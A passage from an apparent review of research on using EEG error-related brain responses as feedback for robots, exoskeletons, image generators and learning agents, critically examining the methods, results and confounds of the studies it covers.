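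The participants switched to another circle after 66 per cent of selection errors but only 42 per cent of execution errors, and they chose the circle with the most misses more often than either of the others. Execution errors produced a larger FRN than selection errors, although Mushtaq and colleagues had expected a smaller one, on the theory that the brain discounts execution errors when it learns which option is best.

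The size of the FRN was related to later choices only after selection errors. People whose FRN differed more between selection errors and rewards were more likely to switch after a selection error (a correlation of −0.48, or −0.39 without one extreme participant). The corresponding correlation for execution errors was 0.07. Switching after an execution error was instead related to an earlier signal at the front of the head and a later one further back. With 29 people, these correlations are uncertain, and the visual difference between yellow and red feedback may account for some of the difference between the waveforms. The participants were also judging their own movements, not a robot's.

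If a robot's user responds in the same way, a larger FRN would be a poor guide to which choice the robot should abandon. The robot might lose 1 point for reaching for the wine and 1.5 points for spilling the water, because the user's brain responds more strongly to the spill. If it spilled the water in 70 per cent of attempts, it would lose an average of 1.05 points when it reached for the water but only 1 point when it reached for the wine, so it would learn to bring her the wrong drink.

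A robot can often avoid this mistake by using its own sensors. If its gripper detects that the glass has slipped, the robot can assign the penalty to its grip and keep its estimate of what the user wants. The brain signal is more useful when the robot's sensors show nothing wrong, as when it delivers the wine perfectly.

Some execution errors may produce no FRN. Mushtaq and colleagues describe experiments by Krigolson and Holroyd in which people showed an FRN when they missed a target or hit an obstacle, but not when a movement strayed and they could still correct it. Other studies did find responses to such deviations, and the responses grew with the size of the deviation.

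### How serious an error is

Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues measured this growth in more detail in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (2023). Sixteen people used a joystick to steer a cursor to a target in three sessions, several weeks apart on average. In 30 per cent of trials, the cursor suddenly veered away from the direction they were steering. The angle was 20, 40 or 60 degrees in the first two sessions, and anywhere from 3 to 60 degrees, in steps of 3, in the last.

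Larger rotations produced larger and earlier responses. The researchers trained a decoder only to distinguish rotated from normal trials, but its estimate of the probability of an error still rose with the angle. In the third session, the average estimate was 0.21 when the cursor behaved normally and 0.86 when it veered by 60 degrees. The increase was roughly linear up to about 30 degrees and then levelled off. This may explain why a 2015 study by Spüler and Niethammer found no difference between rotations of 45 and 180 degrees, since both are well above 30 degrees.

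The decoder's output also reflected how well each person could see the error. On average, participants began to report a rotation with confidence at about 12 degrees. The threshold inferred from each person's EEG had a correlation of 0.60 with the threshold in their own reports. A user with poor eyesight may therefore produce weak responses to errors that she would consider serious if she noticed them.

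People steering the cursor had to correct larger rotations with faster joystick movements, which could have contributed to the larger responses. But responses also grew with the angle in a control condition that used playback instead of steering, which suggests that this increase does not depend entirely on making a correction.

*Slip or fallacy?* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2023), a study of pianists, found less evidence of grading in people who only watch. In the first experiment, 21 pianists played difficult pieces on a silent keyboard, and the researchers compared correct notes with small errors (one white key off) and large errors (two keys off). In the second, 23 other pianists learned one of the pieces by heart, watched silent videos of people playing it, and counted the mistakes.

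| | Correct note | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing (microvolts) | −1.07 | −1.87 | −3.16 |
| Watching (microvolts) | −0.44 | −1.19 | −1.35 |

The players' response grew with the size of the error. The observers responded more strongly to errors than to correct notes, but the difference between small and large errors was not statistically reliable. Albrecht and Bellebaum caution that this does not prove that observers ignore the size of an error. The observers missed many mistakes, undercounting them in 77 per cent of videos on average, and unnoticed errors would make any effect of error size harder to detect. Errors were also rare in the videos, so the observers' stronger response to them could reflect how seldom they occurred.

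Albrecht suggests that the response signals a need to adapt. This would explain the difference, since only the player has to move her hand further after a large error. If so, a user who can steer or stop a robot might show a more graded response than one who can only watch. But the playback result of Iwane and colleagues counts against a sharp division between acting and watching, as does a 2018 virtual-reality study by Spinelli and colleagues, in which observers' responses grew with the size of an avatar's errors.

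In all these studies, severity means distance from the correct movement. The errors were harmless, whether a cursor veered by 60 degrees or a wrong note was two keys away. A robot arm could swing 60 degrees off course through empty air, or drift 5 degrees and hit the heirloom glass. These experiments predict a larger response to the swing, at least until the glass falls. They do not test whether the response grows with the harm an error causes when the deviation stays the same.

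### Machines that misread intention

A brain-controlled machine can err by doing something its user did not intend. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, Kumar, Mitra and colleagues (2025) studied such errors with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's arms. Following a cue, nine healthy people imagined either reaching with the right hand or keeping still. A decoder classified their EEG as one or the other, and the exoskeleton then reached or stayed still to match.

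The participants had to keep up the imagery for six more seconds. If the decoder classified the attempt as a failure, the exoskeleton stopped halfway through the reach and returned, or began to move when they were trying to rest. In the eight people whose data the researchers analysed, these errors produced a positive peak at about 400 milliseconds (3.36 microvolts, against 0.49 in correct trials) and a negative peak at about 600 milliseconds (−2.34 microvolts, against −0.01). A second decoder, trained on the other participants, gave a randomly chosen error trial a higher score than a randomly chosen correct trial about 77 per cent of the time.

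The exoskeleton made another kind of error at the start of a trial, when the decoder failed to recognise the instructed imagery. These errors also blocked what the participants were trying to do, but the averages showed no characteristic error response. A moving bar on the screen was displaying the decoder's current estimate at the time, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it let participants anticipate the failure. They hid the bar during the later six seconds for this reason. If they are right, showing users what an exoskeleton is about to do may remove much of the signal that its designers want to train on.

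Responses to the later errors may not reflect intention alone. An unwanted start or stop is a sudden physical jolt with no equivalent in the correct trials, so the 77 per cent could include a response to the jolt itself. The experimenters also told participants what to imagine, so the study shows a response to a machine departing from an instructed intention. If a participant's attention wandered and she stopped imagining the reach, the exoskeleton would have stopped because it correctly detected the change, but the researchers would still have labelled the trial an error.

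### Human and robot partners

Much of what researchers know about error responses comes from studies of people monitoring themselves. In their review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) point out that researchers know far less about how people monitor another person or an automated system. Responses to the same error could differ depending on whether a person or an automated system made it.

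*Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* (Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 12 people. Each held one end of a frame carrying a tablet and tilted it to roll a virtual ball around a circular track. Another participant or a two-armed robot held the other end. Every few seconds, the game knocked the ball outwards. Brain responses to these knocks, recorded at the front and centre of the head, were stronger when the partner was a robot.

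The game caused the knocks, so participants were not reacting to a mistake by their partner. The ball also moved faster and strayed further from the track with a human partner. The researchers accounted for its path in their analysis, but a difference in how the game played out could still have contributed to the result. The study was exploratory and used only one robot, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to a humanoid, an industrial arm and a wheelchair. It does give designers a reason to recalibrate a decoder before moving it from one kind of partner to another.

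### What a decoder can recover from one trial

Most of these differences come from averages. Mushtaq and colleagues had about 110 trials of each kind of error per person, and at the front of the head the two kinds differed reliably only between 222 and 250 milliseconds. The 2019 study by Czeszumski and colleagues used individual trials in its statistical model, but to estimate an average difference of about one microvolt, not to classify each trial. The gambling study and the comparison of human and robot partners also report group differences. These results don't show that a robot could tell from a single response whose loss it reflects, or whether the user objected to the robot's choice or its clumsiness.

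In their second session, Iwane and colleagues found that the size of an error affects decoding in single trials. They tested the decoder both on EEG segments aligned to the moment of rotation and while it ran continuously.

| Rotation | Detected when aligned | Detected when continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 62% | 35% |
| 40 degrees | 88% | 60% |
| 60 degrees | 94% | 72% |
| None (false alarms) | 6% | 5% |

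An agent could learn something about the size of its errors from these detections even if the decoder reports only "error" or "no error". Suppose the agent loses one point for each detection. With continuous decoding, it would lose an average of 0.72 points for a 60-degree error and 0.35 for a 20-degree error, so over many repetitions it would learn to avoid the larger error more strongly. But the penalty depends on how easily the decoder detects the error, so the agent would still lose less for a small error that matters a lot to the user than for a large, harmless one.

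A decoder with only two classes loses other distinctions. Kumar and colleagues put unwanted starts and unwanted stops into a single error class. A detected error was still enough to identify the right action, because their exoskeleton could only move or rest. If a robot arm has ten possible paths past a glass, one detected error shows only that something was wrong with the path it took. Any of the other nine could be the right one, or the path could have been right and the arm followed it badly.

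Adding more classes would require labeled training examples of each kind of error. In a bandit task, an experimenter can supply those labels by deciding in advance which trials will be misses. In a kitchen, someone would have to ask the user whether she disliked what the robot chose to do or how it did it, which would bring back some of the explicit feedback that the EEG cap was meant to replace.

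## Experiments on whether brain responses reveal personal preferences

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers decided what counted as an error. They chose the target, the winning colour or the cursor's correct direction, and every participant judged by the same standard. In *Inferring subjective preferences on robot trajectories using EEG signals* (2019), Iwane and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether ErrPs would also appear when people judged a machine by their own standards. They recorded EEG while people evaluated a robot's paths around an obstacle. They reported that ErrPs did appear, and that the responses revealed subjective aspects of how each person judged the robot.

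A robot doesn't need EEG to learn standards that everyone shares. Nearly everybody wants a robot arm to avoid hitting a glass, so engineers can program that directly. But if one user is happy with five centimetres of clearance and another wants twenty, the robot needs information about each user.

### How the robot learned a path from brain responses

The wine-glass experiment by Batzianoulis and colleagues (2021) is the most complete attempt to learn personal preferences from brain responses. Thirteen able-bodied adults used a joystick to send a robot arm across a table. For eight of them, a single wine glass stood in the middle. The other five had the arm pick up objects and place them at four positions, with several obstacles in between. The arm steered itself around obstacles, and two numbers set its safety margin and how early it began to turn away.

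In the first phase, which lasted about 40 minutes, the researchers drew both numbers at random for each movement. The arm sometimes passed well clear of the glass and occasionally touched it. Participants released the joystick whenever they felt the arm risked a collision, and the arm then swung further away. On average, each person stopped about 110 movements and let about 295 continue.

The decoder's training examples were half-second stretches of EEG, labeled as errors if they came right after a release and as non-errors if they came from an uninterrupted movement. The person had usually let go before the arm touched anything, so Batzianoulis and colleagues call the detected response "error expectation", a response to a mistake that seemed about to happen.

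In the second phase, the arm adjusted its path by inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of starting with a reward, this method starts with examples of behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain them. It normally assumes that an expert supplied the examples, but here the robot produced them itself, and some were bad. The researchers therefore gave each trajectory a weight that depended on the decoder's output:

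W = 1 − P(ErrP)

The program then searches for the reward that makes the weighted trajectories most probable as a set. This reward forms a ring around the obstacle, and learning widens or narrows the ring. Finally, the program searches for the two steering numbers that best fit the new reward, and the arm uses them for its next movement. This cycle could begin after only three or five random movements.

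As a simplified example of how the weights work, suppose the arm passes the glass at 4, 10 and 12 centimetres, and the decoder's estimates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The plain average of the distances is 8.7 centimetres. With weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the average rises to 10.3 centimetres. The real program fits a whole path instead of averaging distances, but the weights have a similar effect. The fitted path is still drawn towards a disliked path, but less strongly than towards the others.

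This makes the method fairly tolerant of decoding mistakes, which were common. The decoder's live accuracy was only 70 per cent when it ran continuously. In one case, three similar trajectories received weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35. The low weight probably came from a false alarm, but the learned path still ran close to all three.

### What the fall in corrections shows

Batzianoulis and colleagues judged the result by how often participants still released the joystick.

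| Task | Corrections before learning | Corrections during learning |
|---|---|---|
| One glass, 8 people | 60 of 224 movements (27%) | 9 of 336 (3%) |
| Several obstacles, 5 people | 41 of 192 movements (21%) | 24 of 320 (8%) |

The steering numbers the program learned for each person were also closer to the ones that person had accepted in the first phase than to the ones they had rejected.

However, the movements before learning were random, so a robot that kept well away from the glass for everybody would also have needed fewer corrections. Even a robot that gave every trajectory the same weight, without using the EEG, might have done well. Participants accepted about three-quarters of the random movements, and the ones they rejected passed closer to the glass, so a path from the middle of the range was probably acceptable to most people. Batzianoulis and colleagues report no comparison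 with equal weights or with a path learned from another participant's EEG. The fall in corrections therefore shows that the whole system worked, but not how much the brain signal contributed.

There is some evidence that the decoded brain responses did contribute to the arm's paths. Participants whose decoders were less accurate corrected the arm more often, as one would expect if poor weights led to poor paths. The correlation was −0.77 for decoding aligned to the joystick release and −0.66 for continuous decoding. But the data from the 13 participants came from two tasks, and the harder task produced more corrections. If the decoders also performed worse in that task, its difficulty could explain the correlations.

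### Whether the decoder was detecting the joystick

Releasing the joystick itself involves brain activity. It also made the arm change course, which participants could hear from its motors. A decoder could detect brain activity related to any of these events rather than a judgement about the path.

Batzianoulis and colleagues ran a control experiment with two conditions. In one, participants used the joystick as before. In the other, an experimenter held the joystick and never let go, even if the arm hit the obstacle. Participants watched and then rated each movement from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted movements rated 1 to 3 as ones the person would have stopped. The average brain responses to bad trajectories were similar in the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.87, and did not differ reliably at any moment.

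The control makes it unlikely that the joystick explains everything, but only six people produced usable data, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference. The researchers also had to estimate the moment of judgement because there was no release to mark it. They then shifted each person's waveforms in time to match before comparing them, which makes the waveforms look more alike.

Their other argument is that movement should mainly alter the mu and beta rhythms (roughly 8 to 30 cycles a second), whereas the main change over the front midline was in theta. A later analysis of data from the same setup also found a change in the mu band within a tenth of a second of the release, which may have come from hand movement.

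### How much of the response is personal

That later analysis, published in 2023 by the same laboratory, tested whether the decoder's output followed each of 17 participants' own standards. The researchers described every trajectory by the distance the arm travelled, which they called energy efficiency, and its closest distance to the glass, which they called comfort. For each person, they made one map of the combinations at which the person released the joystick and another of those for which the decoder detected an error.

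The two maps, averaged over the group, were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Participants generally rejected short paths close to the glass and accepted longer paths well away from it, but they disagreed about the paths in between.

To look for personal preferences, the researchers compared each person's EEG map with that person's own behaviour and with other people's. The average correlation was 0.65 with the person's own behaviour and 0.51 with other people's. They also trained a classifier on each person's decoder output to predict, from the two features alone, which trajectories people would reject. It was right 89.9 per cent of the time for the same person and 88.1 per cent for others. Both differences were statistically reliable.

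Participants rejected about 27 per cent of trajectories, so a rule that accepts every trajectory would be right about 73 per cent of the time. A standard inferred from a stranger's EEG raises this to 88.1 per cent. Using the person's own EEG instead adds another 1.8 points, or about seven more correct predictions over 400 movements. Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement over the simple rule therefore came from what participants had in common.

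The average probably understates the role of personal preference, because many of the trajectories were clear cases that nearly everybody would accept or nearly everybody would reject. A robot that has already learned to avoid those would mostly take borderline paths, where people differ, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.51 may be more relevant to it. Even so, designers could get most of the benefit by learning from a group of people once and using the result for everyone.

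Brain responses can also differ between people with the same preferences. Two users may want the same clearance but show waveforms with different shapes or timings, in which case each needs a personal decoder to arrive at the same path. A later experiment gives some idea of how large this problem is. In *Customizing the human-avatar mapping based on EEG error related potentials* (Iwane, Porssut and colleagues, 2024), 37 people reached for targets in virtual reality while a program pulled the hand of their virtual body, or avatar, towards the target. A gentle pull makes the task easier, but a strong one makes the body feel as if it belongs to somebody else.

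The program used the decoder's output as a reward and tried 17 strengths of pull, from 0 to 10, until it settled on one. The figures below are for decoding aligned to a known moment.

| Average strength of pull | Personal decoder | Decoder from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants noticed it | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Participants rejected the body as their own | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| The program settled on | 1.96 | 3.93 |

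With personal decoders, the program settled close to the 1.93 that the laboratory had obtained in an earlier study by asking participants directly. This setting was above the level at which people noticed the pull, which suggests that the decoder was detecting more than whether they had noticed it. Using the decoder trained on other people's responses saved about 90 minutes of calibration, but the program then chose a pull much stronger than participants accepted on average. This decoder still detected errors more often as the pull grew stronger, so people share part of the response. However, its estimates covered a narrower range, and Iwane and colleagues suggest adjusting its threshold for each new user.

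These averages don't show that the program found each person's own preference. If one participant is comfortable with a pull of 1 and another with a pull of 3, a program that gives both a pull of 2 matches the average exactly but suits neither. The thresholds also varied so much between people that none of the differences within a column of the table was statistically reliable.

### What the participants had to judge

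The wine-glass experiments come closer to testing personal preference than a task with a fixed target does, because participants judged for themselves when the arm risked hitting the glass. But the researchers still assigned the goal by asking them to release the joystick when it did.

People could set different thresholds for reasons unrelated to preference. Someone who misjudges distances or sits at an awkward angle may expect a collision that isn't coming. Someone else may see that the arm will miss but still dislike having it so close. Both would let go of the joystick at the same moment, and the decoder would treat them alike, but only the first person would stop objecting if she had a better view.

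The labels are a more basic problem because each participant's decoder learned to reproduce that participant's joystick releases, so its output would reflect whatever standard governed them. Even if the EEG had contained only traces of a hand letting go, the decoder would still have recovered each person's standard, because each person let go at a different distance from the glass. The correlations would also still have been higher for the same person than between people. The 2023 result is therefore evidence about the brain's evaluation of the path only if the joystick release can be ruled out as its source. The control for that had six usable participants and compared average waveforms, without a test of whether the differences between people persisted when nobody had a joystick to release.

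The experiment also used too few features to show much about what people wanted. The researchers concluded that ErrPs encode how much weight each person gives to efficiency and to comfort. But the arm can only keep away from the glass by taking a longer path, so the two features rise and fall together. The distance travelled, as the researchers measured it, ranged only from 5.87 to 5.93, or about 1 per cent. It's hard to believe that participants were weighing such a small difference in distance against the safety of a glass. A simpler explanation is that they all cared about clearance but differed in how much they thought was enough.

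A user at home might also care about the arm's speed, its noise or the order in which it does things. The experiments did not vary any of these to test whether people's brain responses would follow their preferences. Participants rejected only about a quarter of the trajectories, so the ones they disliked were also rarer. Their brain responses to these trajectories could therefore reflect rarity, which laboratory experiments have found also produces a response.

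### Choosing between two paths

In 2019, Kolkhorst and colleagues asked people to compare two movements rather than stop a bad one. Participants watched two videos of a robot arm travelling between the same start and end points, then read a statement such as "Path 1 is better than Path 2". Two seconds later, they pressed a button to show whether they agreed. Each of the 14 participants made 144 comparisons. The researchers dropped three people whose recordings contained too many artefacts, probably from blinking.

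The researchers used a decoder to predict from the EEG which path was better, based on the response to the videos, the response to the statement, or both. They then combined the results of nine comparisons to rank the paths. The table gives the accuracy for single comparisons (chance is 50%) and a score for the three highest-ranked paths (maximum 1).

| Source of feedback | Accuracy of one comparison | Ranking score, using the decoder's confidence | Ranking score, using features of the path |
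|---|---|---|---|
| EEG while watching | 63% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| EEG after the statement | 76% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Both | 78% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Button presses | 92% | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Kolkhorst and colleagues concluded that brain signals could identify the right path about as well as button presses. This was true of the first ranking method, even though single comparisons were much less accurate with brain signals. The ranking could make up for this because the decoder's output includes a confidence level. When two paths are about equally good, a button forces the person to pick one, whereas an ambiguous brain response can count for less. With the second method, which also learned which features made a path better, button presses scored 0.85 and brain signals 0.78. A fairer comparison might also include a "not sure" button.

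Most of the accuracy came from responses to the statement. People showed an extra positive response about 400 milliseconds after a false statement. This is a response to the statement rather than to a robot's mistake, and obtaining it requires interrupting the user with a statement after every pair of movements. That may be well worth doing for someone who cannot press a button, but it isn't the effortless feedback that makes ErrPs attractive. For a robot that learns while its user only watches, the relevant accuracy is 63 per cent.

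Kolkhorst and colleagues also chose the preferences for their participants. At the start of each block, they showed participants a reference path, and the correct answer to each comparison was whichever path ran closer to it. Everyone had the same 16 references. When asked after each block, participants said the reference matched their own preference in 78 per cent of cases. That is reassuring, but they had just spent about seven minutes judging other paths against it, which may have made them more favourable to it.

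The remaining 22 per cent of blocks could have been the most informative part of the experiment, because the assigned standard and the participant's own taste may have differed there. If the brain response had followed taste, the decoder's errors in those blocks should have tended towards the path the participant preferred. The reported results don't separate those blocks from the others, and doing so would require knowing which path each participant would have chosen freely.

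### Satisfaction with generated images

The most recent work replaces the robot with image-generating software. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to help people who cannot speak or type, such as some people with motor neurone disease. The system shows the user an image, estimates from EEG whether she is satisfied, and generates another if she does not seem to be.

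To train the decoder, the researchers showed ten healthy people 130 images each. Participants read a description for five seconds, looked at the image beside the description for three seconds, and then chose "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". They immediately rated the image again, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two ratings differed. The decoder used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. This window is much longer than the one in which an ErrP appears, so the decoder may have used signals quite different from ErrPs.

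With equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied trials, guessing would be right half the time. The best decoder, which started from a model pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.7 per cent of the time. A support vector machine, a conventional classifier, reached 77.9 per cent, and a small neural network without pretraining reached 70.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to think the decoder was not just detecting the coming button press. First, accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press and fell as the press approached. Second, removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas lowered accuracy less than removing any other group, whereas removing the frontal electrodes lowered it to 75.9 per cent.

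These results could have other explanations. Electrodes at the sides and back of the head were also informative, and an image that doesn't fit its description may simply look different or make the viewer search it for longer. For example, a viewer has to count the objects if the description asks for seven ice cubes and three coins. The researchers also don't list removing eye-movement signals among their steps for preparing the EEG, so a decoder might partly detect where people looked.

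The researchers discarded trials in which participants were undecided, because an undecided person may not produce a clear response. But people are most likely to be undecided when an image is nearly right, and a system that adapts to personal taste will have to handle many such images. The accuracy of 80.7 per cent was measured on clear cases, so it gives little indication of how accurate the system would be on images that are nearly right.

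The language model GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, so participants were judging whether an image met a request that was not their own. Some descriptions specified facts, such as a number of objects, while others left more room for taste. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind would have shown whether the decoder could recognise a person's dislike of an image as accurately as a factual error, such as the wrong number of coins.

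For the complete system, a decoder that judged the user unsatisfied triggered a revision. A language model then looked at the image, worked out what was wrong and rewrote the description, up to five times. Five people judged the first and the final images. The researchers tested seven image generators, including these four:

| Image generator | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied with final image | Average rating, first to final (out of 5) |
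|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 2.56 to 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 3.31 to 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 3.67 to 4.16 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 4.13 to 4.23 |

The gains are large, but they come from comparing one attempt with as many as six. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement from round to round shows that EEG guided the system, but the EEG signal determined only whether the system tried again. The language model chose what to change, and it had access to both the image and the original description. The results might have been just as good if it had revised every image five times without EEG. The researchers did not report that comparison, or one in which a coin toss determined when to stop.

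The final figures are also hard to reconcile with the decoder's accuracy. With Seedream 4.0, about 42 of every 100 first images were unsatisfactory. A decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time would accept about eight of these by mistake, and they would not be revised. At most 92 of the 100 final images could then be satisfactory, even if every revision succeeded, but the reported figure is 95. The decoder may have been more accurate for these five people, or they may have judged the final images more generously. An appendix also gives success rates of about 70 to 75 per cent for the strongest generators on difficult descriptions, which match neither column of the table.

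Mouse movements and gaze are cheaper signals to record than EEG. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that they were more useful than answer length for predicting which of a language model's answers a user preferred. People with severe paralysis may be unable to use a mouse, but many can still move their eyes.

### What a test of unprompted preference would need

In a better test, participants would choose between ways of doing a job before any EEG recording, without hearing about collisions or seeing a reference path. The researchers would use those choices only to check the decoder at the end. All the options should be safe and finish the job, and people should disagree about which they prefer. For example, the arm might pass in front of a plate or behind it, or bring a drink quickly or quietly. Each option should appear equally often, so that the one a person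 dislikes is not the one she sees least.

Participants would only watch during the recording. They would not release a joystick or prepare a rating, since either would turn a spontaneous reaction into a task. The decoder's training examples would therefore have to come from elsewhere. They could come from other people's recordings, but the avatar experiment suggests that a decoder trained this way can wrongly estimate how much a new user will accept. Obvious errors by the same robot, such as dropping a spoon, would provide examples from the right person. If the decoder then detected responses to new dropped spoons but could not distinguish liked paths from disliked ones, this would suggest that the response to plain mistakes doesn't extend to matters of taste, at least not strongly enough to detect.

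The researchers would also have to show that the personal part of the signal changes the robot's behavior. They could train one robot on the participant's own EEG and another on a stranger's, then have the participant choose between them without knowing whose EEG trained each. To measure how much of the learning depended on EEG, they could train a third robot on the same trajectories with the weights shuffled. If participants preferred both EEG-trained robots to the shuffled one but chose their own over the stranger's only half the time, the robots would have learned what people have in common but nothing useful about the individual.

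## Experiments in which an agent learns from a person watching it

In several experiments, an agent started with little or no knowledge of what to do and learned from the brain responses of a person watching it. These experiments directly test whether the responses are good enough to learn from. Whether they also show an agent learning what its user wants depends on who decided which actions were correct.

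### The training loop

Most of these experiments use the same loop. After each of the agent's actions, a program cuts out the surrounding stretch of EEG, called an epoch. A decoder labels the epoch, and the agent uses that label as the reward to update its policy before it acts again. The person only has to watch or, in some experiments, also give the next command.

In 2010, Iturrate and colleagues used decoded error responses to train a simulated robot, working with two people who had each picked a destination for it. *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015) extended the method to twelve people and three devices: a cursor, a simulated arm and a real robot arm. This time the researchers chose the targets. The participants knew them, but the devices had no information about them. Each device tried movements, received a penalty when the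 decoder detected an error, and learned to reach the target. The method worked for several targets, so the devices had not simply learned one fixed movement.

*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), by Zander, Krol and colleagues, describes an experiment without deliberate teaching. Participants watched a cursor wander over a grid with a marked target. A program decoded their brain response to each move and made the cursor more likely to go in directions that had produced favourable responses. The cursor began to head for the target, though the participants did not know they were steering it.

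Zander and colleagues report that the brain response was larger the more a move departed from what the participant expected. "Expected" has an unusual meaning here, because the cursor moved at random and participants had no reason to predict that it would move towards the target. A response that depends on direction therefore probably reflects the goal and not only how often each move occurs. But the researchers chose that goal. If a participant had privately hoped that the cursor would reach the opposite corner, and her brain had responded accordingly, the cursor would have gone there and the researchers would have counted a failure.

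### A robot arm that learned gestures

Kim and colleagues gave participants more freedom in their 2017 experiment. A person made a hand gesture over a sensor, and a robot arm responded by moving left, right or forward. The arm received four numbers rather than the name of the gesture, three for the direction of the palm and one for how far the hand had closed, and had to learn which movement to make in response.

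This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. The agent observes something, makes one choice and receives one reward, and its choice does not affect what it observes next. The arm's learning algorithm, LinUCB, gave each possible movement a score:

score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

The predicted reward comes from the results of that movement after similar gestures. The uncertainty is high for movements the arm has rarely tried, so the arm sometimes tries them even if their predicted reward is low. A larger α makes the arm explore more. As the arm gains experience, the uncertainty shrinks and the predicted reward increasingly determines the choice.

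To train the decoder, each participant first watched 360 preprogrammed movements. A word on a screen named the correct direction, and the arm went the wrong way 40 times. In the learning session, the decoder checked two overlapping 0.7-second windows around the start of each movement, because nobody knew exactly when the participant would notice a mistake. The arm received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error in either window, and 0 otherwise.

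| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 7 | 7 (two of whom also took part in the simulation) |
| Who chose each gesture | The researchers | The participant |
| Average balanced accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Range between participants | 84–99% | 73–98% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of errors that the decoder detected and the percentage of correct movements that it classified as correct. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. The real arm also improved, but Kim and colleagues did not test this statistically because they were comparing 45 early movements with only 15 later ones.

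Missed errors did more damage than false alarms, because a missed error rewards a wrong movement, while a false alarm only withholds a reward from a correct one. Among the seven people who used the real arm, the more errors the decoder missed, the more mistakes the arm made (a correlation of about 0.90).

Before each session, the researchers gave the algorithm three examples of every gesture, recorded from another person, with perfect feedback. One participant also did the experiment without these examples, and the learning remained stable.

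The experiment is strong evidence that an agent can learn from brain responses alone, because the arm had no other source of reward during the session. With the real arm, participants also chose which way it should go on each trial. The researchers filmed the session and scored a movement as correct if it matched the gesture, so success depended on something the user had chosen.

She could choose only among three commands, though, and the researchers had fixed what each gesture meant. If she had wanted a fist to mean "left" instead of "forward", the initial examples would still have taught the arm to move forward, and the researchers would have scored a move to the left as a mistake. She also gained nothing from having the arm move left. She presumably wanted it to obey her, as any cooperative participant would.

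A wrong movement was unexpected as well as unwanted. *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a paper from the same research centre, describes the errors behind this kind of gesture learning as "deviations from expectation or internal models". A user who makes a "left" gesture both wants and expects the arm to go left, especially once it has learned to do so. The arm would learn the same mapping whether her brain responded to the movement because it was unwanted or because it was unexpected.

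### Whether a gesture could acquire a new meaning

Because the feedback never stops, a user could in theory change what a gesture means and let the arm relearn it. Kim and colleagues pointed this out in 2017 but did not test it.

Three years later, Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner (2020) tested something easier in *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*. Eight people began with three gestures and added a fourth, for "upward", during the session. After 30 trials, a sound signalled that they could add it whenever they chose. In some sessions the arm had already learned one or two gestures, and in others it had learned none.

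With a head start, the arm made few mistakes throughout. Mistakes rose slightly after the new gesture appeared and then fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Without a head start, the arm made many mistakes in the first third of the session and significantly fewer in the second third, even though participants had added the new gesture by then. Mistakes rose slightly in the last third, but not significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the arm can adapt to changes in what the user intends.

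These totals are a poor measure of how well the arm learned the new gesture. Participants could make whichever gestures they liked, and some mostly used two of them. An arm that never learned "upward" would still have a low overall error rate if its user seldom made that gesture.

The arm made more mistakes in sessions with more decoding errors. The correlation was 0.89 without a head start and 0.68 with one. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that decoding affects learning. It surely does, but part of the correlation could arise because more mistakes by the arm lead to more decoding errors, even when the decoder itself is no worse. Suppose a decoder always misses 30 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of correct movements. It mislabels 20 per cent of all movements if the arm errs half the time, but only 12 per cent if the arm errs a tenth of the time.

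The arm can also learn a new gesture without unlearning anything, which isn't true when the user changes the meaning of an old one. Suppose the arm has gone forward after a fist 30 times, with a reward of 1 each time, and the user then decides that a fist should mean "left". Even if the decoder detects the next ten mistakes and each gets a reward of 0, the average reward for going forward is still 0.75. An algorithm that weighs old and new rewards equally, as LinUCB does, may therefore keep the old meaning for some time. Neither experiment measured how long the switch would take.

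### Three games and a stored reward

In the gesture experiments, a person watched every movement the arm learned from. Programs that learn computer games may need many thousands of moves, too many for anyone to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to use fewer brain responses.

*Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, a poster on this work by Agarwal, Xu and colleagues, reports responses from five people who silently watched a program play three simple grid games, Wobble, Catch and Maze. The program moved once every 1.5 seconds. The decoder gave a randomly chosen bad move a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one about 89 per cent of the time in Maze, 83 per cent in Catch and 77 per cent in Wobble.

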